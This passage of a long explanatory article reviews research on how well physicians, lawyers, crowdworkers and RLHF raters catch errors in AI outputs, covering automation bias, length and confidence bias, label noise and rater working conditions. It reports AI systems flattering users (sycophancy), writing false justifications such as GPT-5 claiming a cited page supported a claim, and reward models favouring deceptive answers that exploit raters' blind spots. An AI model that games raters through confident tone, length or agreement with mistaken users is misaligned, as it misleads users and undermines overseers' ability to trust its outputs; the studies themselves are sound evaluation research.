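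A model did the grading, so these results don't measure how attentively physicians read. But a physician who answered only the listed questions would also pass the answer with the wrong dose. The criteria would miss the same error every time, as a lax code test would, so the error is systematic even if each grade is correct. Farrow and colleagues note that researchers have begun to use such criteria as training rewards.

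### Finding one error in five

Raters without a list of criteria have to notice errors for themselves. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested how well they do this, using 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers marked factual errors section by section, and GPT-5 also searched for errors. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then ruled on the sections where these annotations conflicted.

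A typical first-round rater caught 21% of the errors that the medical experts confirmed and 20% of those that the fact-checkers confirmed. When these raters reported an error, the medical experts upheld it 87% of the time. All three groups of raters, including the medical professionals, missed most errors. GPT-5 found 71% of the errors the experts confirmed and 80% of those the fact-checkers confirmed.

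Pairs of raters nevertheless gave the same verdict 85% of the time, because most sections were fine and raters tended to pass the ones that weren't. All the raters agreed on 1,339 sections, but they agreed that there was an error in only six of those. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.15, so the ratings were much less reliable than the raw agreement suggests.

The 20% is probably somewhat too low. The medical experts and fact-checkers saw the comments of whoever had flagged an error, including GPT-5's, and a persuasive comment might have swayed them. They also counted some faults that the first raters weren't told to look for, such as bad citations. And they often disagreed among themselves. Two medical experts gave the same ruling on 81% of sections, and two fact-checkers on 67%. But Cecil and Freedman had little chance of finding errors that both the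 raters and GPT-5 missed, and including those would lower the figure. Even if half of the confirmed errors were not real and the raters had correctly passed all of those, they would have caught no more than about 40% of the rest.

The first-round raters also gave each answer an overall mark for accuracy, which is closer to what raters do when they produce preference data. These marks correlated only loosely with the share of faulty sections (−0.39). When an answer had only one or two sections and all of them contained errors, the most common overall mark was "fully accurate".

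With a detection rate of 21%, the earlier formula implies that a faulty answer would win a majority of comparisons if raters who missed the error preferred that answer more than about 63% of the time. Cecil and Freedman did not ask for comparisons, so how often those raters would prefer the faulty answer is unknown.

### Physicians with a wrong answer in front of them

A rater sees the model's answer before reaching a verdict, and the answer may influence the verdict. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, shows how much this can matter. In mid-2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the recommendations for three of the six cases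 contained planted errors.

Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, while those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. Reading the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants read them, according to NEJM Clinician.

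*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial. In it, 72 physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (uncertainty interval 1.4 to 13.9).

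The effect can be much larger when the task is a single judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale alongside a suggestion supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. The system was fictitious, and its first ten suggestions were all correct so that the radiologists would learn to trust it. Still, their errors went in the direction of the suggestion, so averaging the ratings of more radiologists would not have removed them.

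Two studies of AI in use are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an AI system's responses, a figure that excludes any they missed. Cardiologists overseeing the system usually caught the hallucinations, and cardiologists and the system together made fewer errors overall. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one hallucinated procedure, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it from their notes, but the least experienced left it in.

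The kind of error may explain the difference. A splint that nobody applied contradicts the patient's record. So did many of the details invented in the cardiology answers, such as a feature that was not in the heart scan report. To reject a plausible but wrong diagnosis, a physician has to work through the case independently. Most medical answers that raters see come without a patient record to check against.

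### Patients as raters

People without medical training also rate medical answers, as chatbot users or as general-purpose raters. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians sort GPT-3's answers to patients' questions into accurate and less accurate ones. The researchers then showed a selection of these to members of the public, mixed with doctors' answers from an online service. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them.

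They judged 95% of the accurate AI answers to be valid, 87% of the less accurate ones, and 81% of the doctors'. If they had seen equal numbers of accurate and less accurate AI answers, their verdicts would have been right 54% of the time. Some of the less accurate answers were only doubtful, because an answer could be placed in that group when most of the physicians said "maybe" and none said "no". GPT-3 is long out of date, so the study measures how readily people accepted a wrong answer, but not how often they meet one now.

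The gap between 95% and 87% is small, but it favors the accurate answers. If a lay reader judged one answer of each kind independently, they would give both the same verdict about 83% of the time. In the remaining pairs, the accurate answer would get the better verdict roughly three times out of four. A developer with enough of these ratings could still learn to prefer accurate answers on average, as they could with ratings from the programmers who saw no security difference in most pairs. More ratings would not correct a particular falsehood that most lay readers find more convincing than the truth.

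In the same study, six physicians who did not know the source rated AI and doctors' answers about equally for accuracy. Three others, who knew which answers came from AI, rated those significantly lower. The groups were small and contained different people, but labeling the answers as AI-generated may have biased physicians consistently against them.

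## Lawyers and other professionals judging work products

Lawyers were measuring how consistently they judge documents long before language models could write them. In a lawsuit, one side can ask the other for all its documents on a subject. Reviewers then read the files and decide which ones fall under the request, which lawyers call "responsive" documents.

In *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) describe the goal as handing over all responsive documents that are not privileged, and nothing else. Recall is the share of responsive documents that a team hands over, and precision is the share of handed-over documents that are responsive. A reviewer who overlooks a responsive document lowers recall, and the other side may never learn it exists.

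### Difference of opinion or human error

ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology website, traces the research on inconsistent review back to a 2000 study by Ellen Voorhees. In 2010, Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot compared manual review with computer classification. According to a white paper from ILTA, a legal technology association, human reviewers in their study agreed only in "the 70 percent range". If every document had one right label, the reviewers were wrong at least 10% to 15% of the time on average. If few of the documents were responsive, much of their agreement could also have been due to chance.

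In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2012) ask whether such disagreements are differences of opinion or human error. Agreement rates can't answer this, so someone has to compare each disputed document with the written request. Suppose the request covers all emails about the price of a new valve. A reviewer who rejects an email that reads "we settled on $40 for the valve" has made a mistake. But if the email only complains about the supplier's costs, a careful lawyer could defend either decision. Whether the disagreements are mostly mistakes depends on which kind of email is more common among the disputed ones.

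In an exchange over whether attorneys review documents better than software, Grossman and Cormack (2021) cite evidence that manually screening the software's selections raises precision but lowers recall. Suppose software selects 1,000 documents, of which 800 are responsive, and reviewers remove 150 of the irrelevant ones and 80 of the responsive ones. Precision rises from 80% to about 94%, but a tenth of the responsive documents the software found are lost. A team that checked only the documents it handed over would not detect that loss.

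Grossman and Cormack wrote a comment alleging a material error in a 2020 article that favoured human attorneys. Even specialists in measuring reviewers can disagree about what a comparison of people and software shows.

### Agreement between 0.10 and 0.95

In a more recent project, *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) sorted disagreements between coders, at least informally, into differences of opinion and mistakes. Four law students led by a doctoral student marked the kinds of argument in 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts. At least two people coded each decision independently. The team had already practised on more than 60 decisions and refined its instructions on earlier pilot cases.

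Agreement depended heavily on the kind of argument. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.95 for arguments from earlier cases but only 0.20 for arguments from practical consequences. For arguments from the wording of a law, it fell from 0.54 in the first part of the project to 0.28 in the second, so practice evidently didn't help. A reference to an earlier case is presumably easy to recognise, whereas a remark about consequences can be hard to tell from one about a law's purpose.

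Koref and colleagues tried better definitions, more examples and flowcharts, but agreement on the difficult categories improved only modestly. For the political-science texts in Nakamura and colleagues' study, by contrast, rewriting the instructions more than doubled the agreement score. Koref and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the legal concepts themselves. They report that most disagreements had good grounds for either label and that clear mistakes were rare. This directly answers the question in Grossman and Cormack's subtitle, though it is the team's own judgement and they give no count.

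In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) asked five law students in Quebec to rate GPT-4 Turbo's simplifications of 297 passages from French-language insurance forms. The students spent at most five minutes on each pair of texts and scored from 1 to 10 how well the simplification kept the legal meaning. Legal meaning is harder to check than ordinary meaning. In Quebec law, for example, a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile, so swapping one word for the other can change what a policy covers.

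The five students' agreement on these scores was barely above chance (alpha = 0.10). Three of them often gave full marks, while the other two were much more likely to give the lowest score. Beauchemin and colleagues do not see this disagreement as a problem, because they hold that legal meaning depends on the interpreter.

That explanation is incomplete. The students first placed each simplification in one of three broad bands, which is largely a matter of judgement. They then took off a point for each error, such as leaving out a maximum amount of cover. Two lawyers may disagree about how serious that omission is, but they can check whether the amount is in the simplified text. If three students give a simplification 10 and two give it 1 because they have noticed something missing, the final label is the average, 6.4, which matches nobody's opinion and hides the possibility that the two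 strict students were right.

### Citations that don't support the claim

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two attorneys who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A database search can show that a case doesn't exist, but a reader has to open a real case to find out whether it supports the point it is cited for.

Verma (2026) created such errors in *Is this Citation on Point?* by altering real citations from court opinions and legal briefs. Some alterations replaced the cited case with another. The hardest kept the case but changed the page number, so the cited passage concerned the same dispute but made a different point. Verma treated the original citations as sound and the altered ones as unsound, then asked three legal analysts with litigation experience to judge a sample without seeing those labels.

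Each analyst judged about 23 citations from the opinions and as many from the briefs. On average, they matched the expected labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. One analyst matched 96% of the labels for opinions and another only 77%. The lowest match rate for briefs was 70%.

Only ten citations from each collection were judged by all three analysts. They were unanimous on nine of the ten from opinions and eight of the ten from briefs. With so few items, the true rate of unanimity for briefs could plausibly be from about 45% to 97%.

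Two chance-corrected measures of agreement on the briefs gave very different results. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was −0.07, slightly worse than chance, while Gwet's AC1 was 0.85. Both figures follow if the eight unanimous citations all received the same verdict and one analyst dissented on each of the other two, making 28 of the 30 verdicts identical. In that case, the expected chance agreement under Fleiss' kappa is 88%, just above the 87% of pairs that did agree. Under AC1, it is only 12%.

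Verma prefers AC1 because kappa is unstable when one verdict dominates, which is a fair reason not to read the kappa of −0.07 as evidence of careless work. But if nearly every citation in the overlap called for the same verdict, a high AC1 is weak evidence that the analysts could tell sound citations from unsound ones.

The mismatches with the expected labels also don't directly measure an error rate. An analyst may have accepted an unsound citation or rejected a sound one, but an altered citation may also have supported the claim by accident, as Verma acknowledges. The analysts had the whole cited document, so one who found the support on a different page might have let the wrong page number pass.

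AI systems also made the hardest errors easy to overlook by giving explanations that would mislead a rater who didn't read the cited page. The 14 model configurations that Verma tested caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong page numbers in court opinions. For roughly two-thirds of the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 accepted, it wrote in its explanation that the page stated or directly supported the claim. One such page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City, but GPT-5 wrote that it contained a sentence on how to interpret misleading statements.

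### Legal work of known intended quality

Most legal work has no single feature that makes it right or wrong. A strong brief can lose because the facts are bad, so the outcome of a case is a poor measure of quality. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had Claude Opus 4.6 write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" responses to each of 30 tasks, following instructions that set the level of six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. The tasks came from a collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company, and included drafting questions for a client interview and revising a clause in a client's favour.

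Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and the rest came through Snorkel AI, a data company. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three versions in pairs or scored each version against a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. The lawyers alternated between the two methods and could skip tasks outside their expertise. They produced 1,530 preferences and 1,539 rubric scores.

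| | Comparing two versions | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgements in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks where the pooled judgements put good above intermediate | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Tasks where they put excellent above good | 83.3% | 53.3% |
| Tasks where they put excellent above intermediate | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

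(A tie between two rubric scores counts as half in the first row.)

The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These figures exaggerate how much better an individual lawyer did by comparing, because pooling the judgements of about 17 lawyers turned a modest advantage into a large one.

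The lawyers' comparisons were close to what independent errors would produce. If 17 lawyers each chose the intended winner 66.9% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. The pooled judgements were right in 91% of cases. Independent errors would also make two lawyers agree on which level was better 55.7% of the time, and they agreed 55.3% of the time. This evidence suggests that a developer could get a reliable ranking from fairly unreliable lawyers by asking enough of them.

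However, lawyers compared exactly the same pair of texts only three times, because Claude had written 50 versions at each level. The 55.3% therefore measures whether lawyers preferred the same level of quality. It would not detect a mistake in a particular memo that would fool most lawyers.

Rubrics did worse partly because they often failed to distinguish between the versions. Two versions compared on a single criterion received the same number of points about three quarters of the time. The medical criteria that Farrow and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. Small questions worked better for Krishna and colleagues, but their raters checked only whether a summary was faithful to its source.

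### Whether the intended order is the right one

The lawyers' comparisons went against the intended order 33% of the time, but this is an error rate only if that order is correct. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the approach and found the differences realistic. In a further check, GPT-5.4 picked the excellent version over the good one 69 times out of 100, and the good one over the intermediate one 67 times. Yang and colleagues chose such subtle differences because some other ways of creating them made the better version too easy to spot.

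A memo written under instructions to be excellent may still turn out worse than one written to a lower standard. If this happened in one pair in five, lawyers who judged 78% of pairs correctly would score about 67%, as they did here.

Length is a bigger problem, because the version with the higher intended quality was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. A rater who always picked the longer version would have scored higher than every lawyer in the study. The lawyers clearly weren't doing that, but a shared preference for longer texts would have raised their scores.

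Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons. They kept the excellent version and had Claude rewrite the weaker one to be longer. If the excellent memo had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target was 3,000. These lawyers preferred the excellent versions 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% of the time after it.

Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. If being longer helps exactly as much as being shorter hurts, then

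50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7,

so L is 13.3 percentage points and Q is 7.0. About two-thirds of the advantage over guessing went with length. Between versions of equal length, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent one only 57% of the time. The uncertainty range for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the lawyers may have responded to little besides length and whatever comes with it.

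The lawyers may have mistaken length for quality. In that case, their errors looked random only because the original key concealed the bias, and a reward model trained on such preferences would learn to favour long memos. Alternatively, the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, so preferring them was not a mistake. Yang and colleagues can't distinguish between the two explanations.

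Two other results make the key harder to trust. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience chose the intended winner 74% of the time, but those with 20 years or more chose it only 56% of the time. Senior lawyers may be worse at this task, or they may care less for the thoroughness that the instructions produced. When GPT-5.4 scored the versions with the rubrics, it deducted more from those meant to be better, with averages of 1.9 points for the intermediate ones, 2.3 for the good ones and 3.0 for the excellent ones. A longer memo has more room for faults. Removing the deductions made little difference to the human scores, though.

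The speed of the comparisons also suggests that many lawyers did not read everything they were comparing. Typical differences in length suggest that the three versions of a task totaled roughly 4,400 words, which would take 18 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Three comparisons at the median speed took less than six minutes, enough time to read about a third of the text, not counting any contract or court filing it was based on. At $125 an hour, the rate Yang and colleagues used to value the time of lawyers from Snorkel AI, a comparison made at the median speed costs about $4, so 50,000 would cost $200,000. Comparisons based on a full reading would cost several times as much.

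### What agreement between experts leaves out

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, also relies on comparisons of this kind and covers professional tasks in many fields, not only law. Experts in such a test could agree closely because of the quality of the work or only because of its presentation.

Developers also use language models as automatic graders and check them against experts. In Yang and colleagues' study, the small model GPT-5.4-mini ranked the versions more like the lawyers than the larger GPT-5.4 did, with average rank correlations of 0.611 and 0.375. Surface features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings predicted the choices of GPT-5.4-mini with a score of 0.75, those of the lawyers with 0.67 and those of GPT-5.4 with 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The small model may have matched the lawyers better because it relied on the same features.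 Yang and colleagues didn't test this, but the possibility makes agreement with experts weak evidence that a grader catches what experts miss.

Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended winner in 89% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. This result is hard to interpret because another Claude model had written the texts and the intended winner was almost always the longer one.

Suppose an "excellent" memo cites a real case for a rule that the case doesn't contain. A lawyer who spends two minutes comparing it with another memo is unlikely to open the case, and a second lawyer probably won't either. They agree that the memo is better, and an automatic grader that has the memo but not the case may well agree too. To measure how often lawyers miss such a citation, researchers would have to plant one in a memo and then ask lawyers to compare that memo with another. Verma instead asked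 lawyers to check a citation already marked for review.

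## Errors found in ratings already used for training, and how such ratings are made

Most raters in the studies above were working for an experiment. Checking ratings that a developer had already used for training gives more direct evidence of whether training data contain rating errors. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues checked answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked "flawless".

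CriticGPT, an error-finding model, wrote one critique for each of a large number of these answers. When a critique reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, the second rater agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless. The reviews with critiques found hundreds of errors, even though CriticGPT had been trained to criticise code and most of these tasks did not involve code.

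### What the 24% and the 6% measure

The 24% covers only the answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and McAleese and colleagues don't give the share of "flawless" answers this represents. If it was a quarter, 6% of all "flawless" answers would have confirmed faults, and if it was three quarters, 18% would. Any faults that CriticGPT missed would add to these figures. The training data also contain answers that raters criticised, and a check of "flawless" answers can't show how accurate those lower ratings were.

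The 6% is no easier to convert into an error rate, because it includes a fault only if the second rater noticed what the first one missed. If second raters never object to a sound answer but notice only half of all substantial faults, 12% of the "flawless" answers are faulty. If they notice only 21%, the detection rate that Cecil and Freedman measured for medical answers, the share is 29%. But if some second raters objected only because they were stricter or disliked an answer's tone, the true share could be below 6%.

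CriticGPT selected answers that were more likely to be faulty, and its critiques also showed the second rater where to look, so the gap between the two figures doesn't mean that critiques made raters four times better at finding faults. To separate the two effects, other raters would have to review the same answers without the critiques, and McAleese and colleagues don't report such a test.

False but persuasive critiques could also have inflated the 24%. McAleese and colleagues warn that CriticGPT invents some problems, and that these could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. If CriticGPT reported problems in 100 answers, of which 15 were really faulty, and reviewers confirmed 14 of the real faults but also believed 10 of the 85 false reports, they would record 24 faulty answers, 10 of them wrongly. False critiques would need to convince reviewers only about one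 time in eight. This seems quite possible, given that physicians in the Pakistani trial followed ChatGPT's planted errors.

Some evidence points the other way. McAleese and colleagues used a more cautious version of CriticGPT, which made fewer false reports than their main one. In another part of the study, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them rather than accepting them all. A reviewer can also dismiss a correct critique, which would make the 24% too low.

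The evidence shows only that some of ChatGPT's training ratings were wrong, probably including at least a few per cent of the "flawless" ones. The errors found were all too lenient because the sample contained only top-rated answers, which can't be underrated. We would need to know what the overrated answers had in common to tell whether the model would learn from these errors.

### Confident answers hide factual errors

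A confident tone is one possible cause of rating errors. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to write some outputs authoritatively and persuasively, and others cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic. The remaining outputs had no such instruction.

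One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each output, a second rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive it was. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and treated their own verdicts as the gold labels. The crowdworkers found fewer errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall grew with the confidence of the text:

| Tone of the output | Shortfall in factual errors | Shortfall in misrepresentations of the source |
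|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5.3 points | 7.9 points |
| No instruction | 16.2 points | 10.6 points |
| Assertive | 22.3 points | 16.9 points |

(Each figure is the researchers' error rate minus the crowdworkers' error rate, in percentage points. Refusals to answer are left out.)

These are net figures, so an error wrongly marked in a correct output cancels out one missed in a faulty output. Crowdworkers may therefore have missed more errors than the table shows.

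Hosking and colleagues expected complicated language to impress raters in the same way, but it didn't. The shortfall in factual errors was 19.8 points for outputs in simple words and 14.3 points for outputs in technical language. The effect in the table therefore seems to come from confidence rather than from sounding clever.

Crowdworkers could miss a fifth of the errors in every kind of output and still rank the outputs correctly, so a shortfall alone wouldn't mislead a reward model. In this experiment, however, they got part of the order wrong. They reported more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in those written without instructions, while the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious ones were shorter and made fewer claims. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' verdicts would learn to rate the cautious style as less accurate, even though it was more accurate.

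This is better evidence than any agreement rate that raters err in a consistent direction. But the researchers who supplied the gold labels also had a hypothesis to test, and Hosking and colleagues concede that these labels are not strictly unbiased. The raters were non-specialist native English speakers, recruited online, who judged answers on everyday topics. A chemist may be much harder to fool with a confident answer about chemistry.

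The link between confidence and overall quality is looser. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality scores, but this may be because good answers sound more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, with 900 outputs, refusing a reasonable request lowered an output's quality score by about one point, while a factual error lowered it by about a third of a point. The second figure may be too low because the crowdworkers who marked the errors missed some that may have lowered the scores given by the other group.

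Asking raters about facts separately doesn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an output with one written for a different request, as an attention check. Crowdworkers gave the misplaced output a lower rating 97% of the time. But they also marked it as having more factual errors, even though showing an output with the wrong request doesn't make its statements false. Their overall impression of the output evidently affected their answers about factual errors.

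Models may learn raters' preference for confidence through training. At a given level of quality, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, wrote more assertively than a Cohere model trained on preference scores in a different way. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the two models differ in many other respects.

### Well-written agreement with a mistaken user

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users. It became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for excessive flattery. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already looked for its source in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), using HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons of AI responses that Anthropic released in 2022.

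They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the dataset's helpfulness portion. For each pair, GPT-4 recorded which answer was more polite, more truthful, better at matching the user's beliefs and so on, for 23 features. A statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from these features alone. It was right for 71.3% of pairs not used to fit it, about as often as a large reward model given the full answers (about 72%), so the features captured most of what could be predicted.

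Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose, but its effect was small. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and a 56% chance corresponds to a gap of only 0.24 in reward score. Raters also favored truthful answers, and favoring agreement is harmless when the user is right.

To study cases where the user is wrong, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that reading in the dark causes blindness. For each one, a model wrote an answer that explained the mistake and an answer that supported it. For the supporting answer, the model was told to deceive people subtly, and a reward model picked the best of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers, who were not allowed to look anything up, compared each pair, for a total of 1,330 comparisons.

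The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Sharma and colleagues show the human rates in a chart but give no figures in the text. For the hardest misconceptions, they report that the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred the answer that supported the misconception 45% of the time.

On 45% of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model scored the false answer higher. Unlike a rater whose judgements vary, a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so optimisation would keep moving towards the false answer. Sharma and colleagues demonstrated this by sampling 4,096 answers from a deliberately sycophantic model and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers left the user's mistake uncorrected. A perfect judge choosing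 from the same answers would have reduced this to about 25%.

Their most quoted figure is that the same reward model preferred the supporting answer 95% of the time when the truthful one was a bare denial such as "That seems wrong to me." This figure is less informative because a reasonable person might also mark down a denial that tells the user nothing.

The gold labels are least reliable for the hardest misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated a statement to be true, so any true statement included by mistake would probably count as hard. The hardest group includes the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, which is at least arguable, and the researchers acknowledge that some entries may be factual. Claude 2's reward model was also trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements, with the human ones covering helpfulness, so some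 of its preferences may not come from people.

The crowdworkers had an easier task than real users in one respect, because they hadn't just stated the misconceptions themselves and probably didn't hold them. A user who rates a reply to their own mistaken claim has more reason to prefer one that agrees.

A newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), suggests the problem is smaller. It re-examined HH-RLHF and two other public datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, using a grading method that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing was right. Raters should reward agreement with a correct user, and Sharma and colleagues could easily have counted some of that agreement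 as flattery in their analysis of 23 features.

The two results are compatible if raters reward truth in most conversations but reward agreement in the few where they can't tell that the user is wrong. An average over the dataset would then look reassuring, as the raters' overall accuracy of 88.5% did in the example with ten hidden flaws.

### Three error rates for one dataset

Researchers have also tried to count the wrong labels in HH-RLHF, with very different results. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are noisy. *RLTHF* (2025) treats 25% as wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) confirmed 3,873 flawed records, or about 2% of the roughly 160,000 training comparisons. None of these figures comes from experts re-rating the whole dataset, and the methods count different things.

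The 39% is an algorithm's estimate, and it can't be a rate of random flips. If 39% of labels had flipped at random, even a predictor that knew every original preference would match only 61% of the recorded labels. The reward model that Sharma and colleagues mention reached about 72% on the helpfulness data. Unless that part of the dataset is much cleaner than the rest, either the estimate is too high, which is the simpler explanation, or many of the supposed errors follow a pattern that a model can learn, which would be worse.

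The 25% in *RLTHF* is the share of labels that differed from the predictions of a reward model trained on the same dataset. Such a label isn't necessarily wrong. If people are split 70 to 30 on which of two jokes is funnier, a reward model will predict the majority's choice, and the other 30% of labels will differ from its prediction even though nobody has made a mistake. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that the paired answers in HH-RLHF are much more alike than those in some other datasets, so HH-RLHF probably contains many pairs in which neither answer is clearly better.

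Flipping the disputed labels nevertheless seemed to help. *RLTHF* trained one model on the original labels and another on the corrected ones, and the second did better overall. The paper concludes that flipping fixed more labels than it spoiled. This may be right for occasional mistakes, but flipping would make the data worse where most raters make the same error. In the pairs of programs with hidden flaws, 70% of raters chose the flawed program, so a reward model trained on their ratings would learn to prefer it too. It would then disagree with the 30% who had chosen correctly, and flipping their labels would remove the only correct judgements in the data.

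*First-Order In-Context Shapley* found its 3,873 flawed records by looking for contradictions between similar pairs. Its method flagged about 8,500 records, and an arbitrator confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the resulting pairs. The 41% is therefore the method's success rate and does not estimate the error rate in the other 150,000 or so comparisons. Checking each record on its own would have missed over 99% of the confirmed errors, because they look wrong only when compared with similar cases.

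These errors appear to be harmless. When the researchers trained a model on the data, it learned the opposite of the flawed ratings because similar records outweighed them. But the method can find an error only if it conflicts with similar records. If raters made the same mistake throughout a group of similar pairs, the audit would miss it.

### When the same person gives two answers

Another way to look for errors without gold labels is to check whether raters contradict themselves. To check this, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) re-analysed ratings from two existing datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In the first, PRISM, people scored AI responses out of 100. The researchers found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points.

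In 44 of those cases, the prompt and response were identical, yet the scores differed by an average of 35 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning the rater had no real preference and gave a number because the form required one. Another 14 came from questions that a person could reasonably see in two ways, such as whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive.

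Scores like these are mostly noise, and a reward model would average them out. The second dataset, PluriHarms, may have a more serious problem. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, and 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between requests that had the same meaning but different wording. One person rated a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

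The inconsistent raters were also more lenient. People who contradicted themselves less than the median rated requests 13 points more harmful, on average, than the others did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests, consistently toward harmful because the remaining raters were stricter.

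This doesn't mean that 18.6% of the original verdicts were wrong, because how harmful a request is has no gold label, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim to have one. Part of the pattern may also come from how raters use the scale. Someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 can hardly change a rating by 15 points, so a severe rater will look consistent whether or not they read carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

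The inconsistencies remained among raters who passed attention checks, so inattention alone doesn't explain them. Neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted who would be inconsistent. A developer therefore couldn't remove the problem by screening applicants. It would have to show raters some items twice, which most preference datasets don't do.

### Ten minutes for a task

AI developers publish little about the preference data they use now. HH-RLHF dates from 2022 and the "flawless" answers from 2024 or earlier, and neither shows how raters work on current models. Developers rarely disclose how many raters they use, how long each rating takes or how often a second rater disagrees. The Nation (2025) reports that even the number of contractors working on Google's products is not public, and quotes one estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten firms. Most of what outsiders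 know about working conditions comes from raters who talked to journalists.

The best-known reports concern GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned firm whose workers rate the output of Google's assistant, Gemini. The Guardian published an article about them in September 2025, which Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. It describes how a recruiter approached Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, in 2024 about a vaguely described writing job. Instead, she rated what Gemini had written, including summaries of meeting notes and chats. She had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, according to an extract in Briefly's *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google's AI to seem smart*.

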